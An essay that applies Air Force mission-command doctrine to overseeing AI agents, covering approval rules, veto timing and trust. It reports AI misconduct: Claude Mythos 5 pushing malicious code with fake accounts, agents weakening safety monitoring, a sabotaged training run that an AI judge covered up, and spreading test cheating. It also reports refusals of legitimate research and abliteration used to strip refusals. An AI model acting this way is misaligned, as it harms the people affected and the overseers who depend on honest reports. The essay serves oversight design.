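The doctrine warns that giving subordinates too little authority may encourage them to go beyond their limits, and that giving them too much may result in "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". When an AI agent works around a restriction, its overseer can easily miss that the job was impossible within the agent's permissions. The overseer will probably want to tighten those permissions, but that would make the next workaround more tempting. The overseer should either grant the missing access or withdraw the job.

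Air Force doctrine offers less guidance for when a subordinate misunderstands the authority they have been given. A footnote acknowledges that no mechanisms yet exist to prevent such misunderstandings, and the recommended remedies are mostly familiar, such as clear orders, back briefs and regular reviews.

### Decisions that stay at the top

Some missions may need centralized execution, which means that higher command directs the details as well as the purpose. The U.S. Air Force gives six examples:

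- high-value targets
- time-sensitive targets
- politically sensitive missions
- covert or clandestine operations
- offensive cyber operations
- the use of nuclear weapons.

The joint commander may centralize control of some missions to manage their strategic effects and risks, even if this reduces tactical efficiency. These missions needn't be harder to fly than others, but a crew that can hit a target may not be able to see what the attack would do to an alliance. Central control can also cover time-sensitive targets, even though approval takes time, because striking one often means diverting aircraft from other missions.

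A matching rule for AI agents would have a human decide whenever an action can't be undone or its consequences reach well beyond what the agent can see. Deleting the only copy of a database meets the first condition, and announcing a product recall meets both. The rule would also cover any change to the agent's own monitoring or permissions, even a reversible one, because such a change can keep the overseer from noticing that something needs reversing. The OpenAI agents that weakened their company's safety monitoring would have needed approval under this rule.

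Tomašev and colleagues also make reversibility central. An agent can undo drafting an email, for example, but not sending it. If an agent fails at a reversible task, their system may automatically give the task to another agent. If the task is irreversible and highly critical, the system must stop it immediately or refer the failure to a human. Stopping immediately isn't always safe, though, because an agent that stops halfway through moving patient records may leave a hospital with two incomplete sets. For tasks like this, the overseer should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop.

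Long chains of delegation raise the same problem, because the person at the top can't inspect every agent below. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, at fixed points in the chain, an agent must stop and ask the human for renewed authority unless it accepts full liability for everything that follows.

The U.S. Air Force says commanders and operators should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" where force is involved. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, set a design requirement in almost the same words. Neither text requires a person to approve every action. The Air Force also wants its people to train alongside their machines so that they learn when to be sceptical of them.

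### Command by negation

For everything else, the Air Force recommends "command by negation rather than micromanagement". Subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander forbids it. The commander doesn't have to approve each action, but this works only if the commander can see what is about to happen in time to object.

That time can run out quickly. Suppose ten agents each take 12 consequential actions an hour, and a person needs one minute to review each action. Reviewing all 120 would keep two people busy for the full hour. If only one person is available and each action goes ahead after ten minutes unless vetoed, at least half the actions will go ahead unreviewed.

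Reviewing one action in ten takes only 12 minutes an hour, but a reviewer who chooses actions at random has a 90% chance of missing any particular harmful one. Even if the agents take five harmful actions in that hour, the reviewer has a 59% chance of seeing none of them. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often agents make mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop a rare disaster.

If 12 of the 120 actions are irreversible, the reviewer could make better use of the same 12 minutes by checking every one of them and leaving the rest to be sampled later. The permission system, rather than the agent, should sort actions by type, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge how dangerous it is. This sorting still misses harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps, like the AI secretary's refusals to meet students, so somebody also has to look at the agents' work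 as a whole.

A veto also has to arrive before the harm. Reading a log of sent emails an hour later is an audit, which may improve tomorrow's instructions but can't recall today's emails. The overseer therefore has to choose what happens if nobody responds:

| Kind of action | If the overseer is silent |
|---|---|
| Easy to undo, with limited effects | The agent goes ahead, and a person checks a sample later |
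| Harmful only after a delay, or easy to cancel for a while | The agent goes ahead after a waiting period long enough for a veto |
| Irreversible or high-stakes | The agent waits for approval |

Only the first two rows are command by negation. In the second, an overseer who stays silent may agree, be asleep or never have received the message, so the system should start the waiting period only once someone has confirmed that they are on duty. In the third, waiting can itself do harm, and an overseer who expects that should grant conditions-based authority beforehand.

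More requests for approval don't necessarily mean more control. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests begin to approve them by habit. They propose letting routine actions through and making the reviewer give reasons when the system is uncertain or meets something unexpected. But AI models tend to be confident even when they are wrong, so the cases that most need a reviewer may not trigger a request. It is safer to set fixed rules for the most dangerous actions and use the model's uncertainty only to add further checks.

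People can also lose the ability to intervene well. If agents do all the routine work, their overseers see only emergencies and have too little practice to handle them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, which sacrifices some efficiency to keep their skills up.

Finally, a veto has to reach every agent. Stopping an agent that has created helpers may leave the helpers running with valid credentials. Tomašev and colleagues' framework would cancel credentials along the whole delegation chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. An overseer should be able to cancel them without the agent's cooperation, and should test this ability before the agents start work.

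## Trust, responsibility and errors shared by many agents

An overseer who can't review every action has to trust the agent with the rest. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, mutual trust means commanders and subordinates are confident in each other's reliability and competence. The Air Force tells its commanders that they can't order people to trust each other. People earn trust over time, through shared experience. A failure need not destroy trust, but incompetence, dishonesty and pride quickly wear it down. Where trust is missing, staffs tend to add reports and controls until they are trying to watch everything.

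### What testing can establish

Competence is the part of trust that an overseer can best reproduce with an AI agent. An agent can attempt thousands of trial tasks in a week, and the overseer can repeat one task with small changes to see what makes the agent fail. Hepworth and colleagues call the result confidence rather than trust, because the commander learns to rely on the machine without the machine learning to trust the commander.

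Integrity is harder to test. An officer who has served with someone for years has seen how they behave when they are tired, in the wrong, or unaware that anyone is watching. A test covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Long acquaintance with a machine can also mislead people. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function favours familiar data. The soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty and treat the vehicle like a military working dog.

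Too little trust also does harm. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, recall that the French army of 1940 had tanks better than Germany's in many respects. But its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an attack, so they dismissed what the tanks made possible.

### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code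 to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. A long-running agent periodically summarises its earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary just before the attack. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

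After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested often attacked in situations where the models had answered that an attack would do harm. For some of the six, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

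An overseer therefore learns little about what an agent will do by asking it what would be harmful. Reading its reasoning may not be enough either. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers also have. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found were for continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that a monitor could accept the excuse.

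### Trust earned in exercises

The researchers also ran the models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Later Claude models did so far less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But these later models were also far more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing whether they would respect limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

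The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognize tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which. OpenAI's results worsened, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools' output was fabricated.

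Aircrew also know when they are in an exercise, and some fly more carefully for an examiner than they usually do. Their commander can make up for this by working alongside them on ordinary days. An overseer can come closest to this by giving an agent real work with little authority and studying the records. A clean record is still limited evidence, because an agent that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a fault, even if it can't tell a test from real work.

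Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test. An overseer should give a failed exercise more weight than a passed one, and should not let a run of passes replace limits on what the agent can access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson about the institute's own work and calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

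### Who answers for what an agent does

Air Force commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. A human subordinate who accepts authority is also answerable for how they use it, and a superior can retrain, relieve or punish them.

Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that AI agents break this arrangement. He is an Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents as a hobby to find underpriced computer hardware. He describes mission command as centralized planning and decentralized execution, close to the older air-power formula. He can remove a failing agent from a mission, but it has no career to lose and no guilty mind in the legal sense. He concludes that the commander must own all the risk, including the risk from tasks that agents hand to other agents, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by blaming their agents.

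In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", meaning that the consequences of an agent's action fall on people and institutions, not on the system that chose it. He is mainly concerned with what happens before the action. Suppose an agent has to fix a physics simulation that keeps crashing. It could loosen an error tolerance or remove a diagnostic check, and the run would finish with its scientific fault hidden. A scientist tempted to do this knows that it could damage their career. Engineers may later retrain the agent or shut it down, but that prospect doesn't restrain it the way the risk to a career restrains the scientist.

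DeBardeleben accepts that the law already holds companies liable for the products they use, but points out that liability mostly applies after the damage is done. It protects people only if it leads the company to narrow the agent's permissions and have someone independent approve risky changes. He is also wary of building agents that fear consequences, because an agent with a stake in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

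Nichols's rule has a serious weakness, because it could blame someone who could not have foreseen or prevented the act. An overseer usually didn't train the model and can't inspect it for hidden flaws, and an agent may do the damage in seconds. The Air Force warns that if commanders have to answer for things reasonably beyond their control, they will protect themselves by centralizing and withholding authority. Applied strictly, the rule would discourage the delegation that Nichols wants.

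Hepworth and colleagues would instead secure accountability across the whole military unit, through its shared controls and norms. They reject the idea that autonomous machines leave nobody responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. In the July test, for example, Anthropic trained the model, and the institute chose to connect it to the internet with safeguards off. But when many people each own part of a decision, each can blame someone else. Captain Esther Yoon argued in a 2021 paper that linking everything to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff and makes individuals avoid risk, according to *Mission Command*, a research guide from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM).

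The two answers work better together. One named person should have to account for the decision to use the agents, including their task, their permissions, the tests they passed and who was on watch. That person should explain a failure and put it right even if nobody could have foreseen it, but any punishment should depend on what the person knew and could have done. The developer should answer for flaws that no reasonable overseer could have found. Nichols suggests keeping records of model versions, mission orders, agents' taskings and human interventions, which would help an investigator tell these cases apart.

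### Losing the subordinate who can refuse

A human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order. In a 2024 thesis that T2COM summarises, Dash Dalrymple argues that delegating decisions to AI risks removing this check. A commander who wants to commit a crime with human troops needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or report it. With AI agents, the commander might need nobody else. Dalrymple recommends programming AI with conservative ethical rules and giving its human operators formal training in ethics.

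Developers can train models to refuse tasks, and some models already refuse often. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. These models were refusing legitimate work, and a soldier who did so as readily would be a poor safeguard.

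Whoever controls a model can also remove its refusals. Nichols does this to his own agents with abliteration, a technique that alters a model so that it stops refusing. He does it because vendors build in refusals to limit their liability or satisfy a foreign government, and these refusals interfere with his missions. For military use, he proposes that engineers train the altered models on the law of war and that officials test them before release. This could preserve some lawful refusals, but the organisation giving the orders would decide which ones. For the refusals to check a commander as Dalrymple intends, an outside body would have to test them and control changes to the model.

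Copies of one model don't make independent moral judgments, so if an order is worded in a way that one copy accepts, the others will probably accept it too.

### When every agent has the same flaw

Commanders usually expect their subordinates to make different mistakes, so if one pilot misreads a map, another can notice. But copies of an AI model share the same weights (the learned numbers that produce its behaviour), so an input that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

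Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance of making a particular error. If they err independently, the chance that all ten make it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is practically zero. If a single flaw they all share causes the error, the chance that all ten make it is 1%.

Ten agents make the same number of errors on average whether their errors are independent or come from a shared flaw. If the errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one agent errs, but the other nine are usually right and could catch the mistake. With a shared flaw, errors occur less often, but all ten agents err together, so none of them can catch the mistake. Even a small overlap matters. If a shared cause accounts for only one in a hundred of each agent's errors, the chance that all ten fail together is still about 0.01%.

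Real agents fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. Copies of one model often respond differently to the same task because their instructions vary and their output is partly random. Human crews aren't fully independent either, as the B-52 crews over Hanoi found when they all had to follow the same bad orders. But those crews knew what was wrong, whereas copies with a shared flaw may all make the same error with high confidence.

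The main reply, from Nichols, is that once engineers find a shared flaw in one copy, they can correct every copy by retraining the model, which nobody can do with a thousand soldiers. This works only if they find the flaw before it does serious harm and they control the model's weights, which a customer of a commercial model usually doesn't. Nichols notes that Anthropic has trained experimental models with hidden behaviour that survived safety training. He would therefore use foreign models only where one such failure is survivable.

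A second copy of the model makes a poor reviewer for the same reason. DeBardeleben describes a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI judge that reviewed its work shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage. He recommends reviewers with a different task, different information or a different underlying model. Using a model from another developer helps only partly, because companies train their models on similar material. In the replays of the July incident, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked after acknowledging the harm.

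### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also pick up a fault from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test cases. An agent that couldn't finish was supposed to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

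When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because some problems probably tempted whole teams to cheat. But when Vaid planted the cheats, a single accepted one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 17% to 58% in another.

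Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no "accepted" labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, it did carry over within a single conversation: 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

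All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, similar things have happened in less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in a case involving OpenAI agents, a message board may have reinforced their behaviour more than it caused it, because they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already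 looking for ways to cheat.

Testing each agent alone therefore doesn't test the team. A team test should include a shared record containing some bad work, to see whether the agents copy it. The overseer should also be careful when announcing how the work will be judged. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. They apparently treated the grading rule as permission, although their instructions still forbade cheating.

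Agents may still cheat after reading a cheat that a reviewer has caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them next went on to cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid suggests running hidden tests before the system accepts any work, and getting warnings from honest agents to others before then too. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, though Vaid hasn't tested it.

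These results complicate the advice to give everyone the same picture. Agents that can read all of each other's work can build on it, but they can also copy its worst shortcuts. Splitting a large group into teams with separate records would limit how far one cheat could spread, but the teams would duplicate some work.
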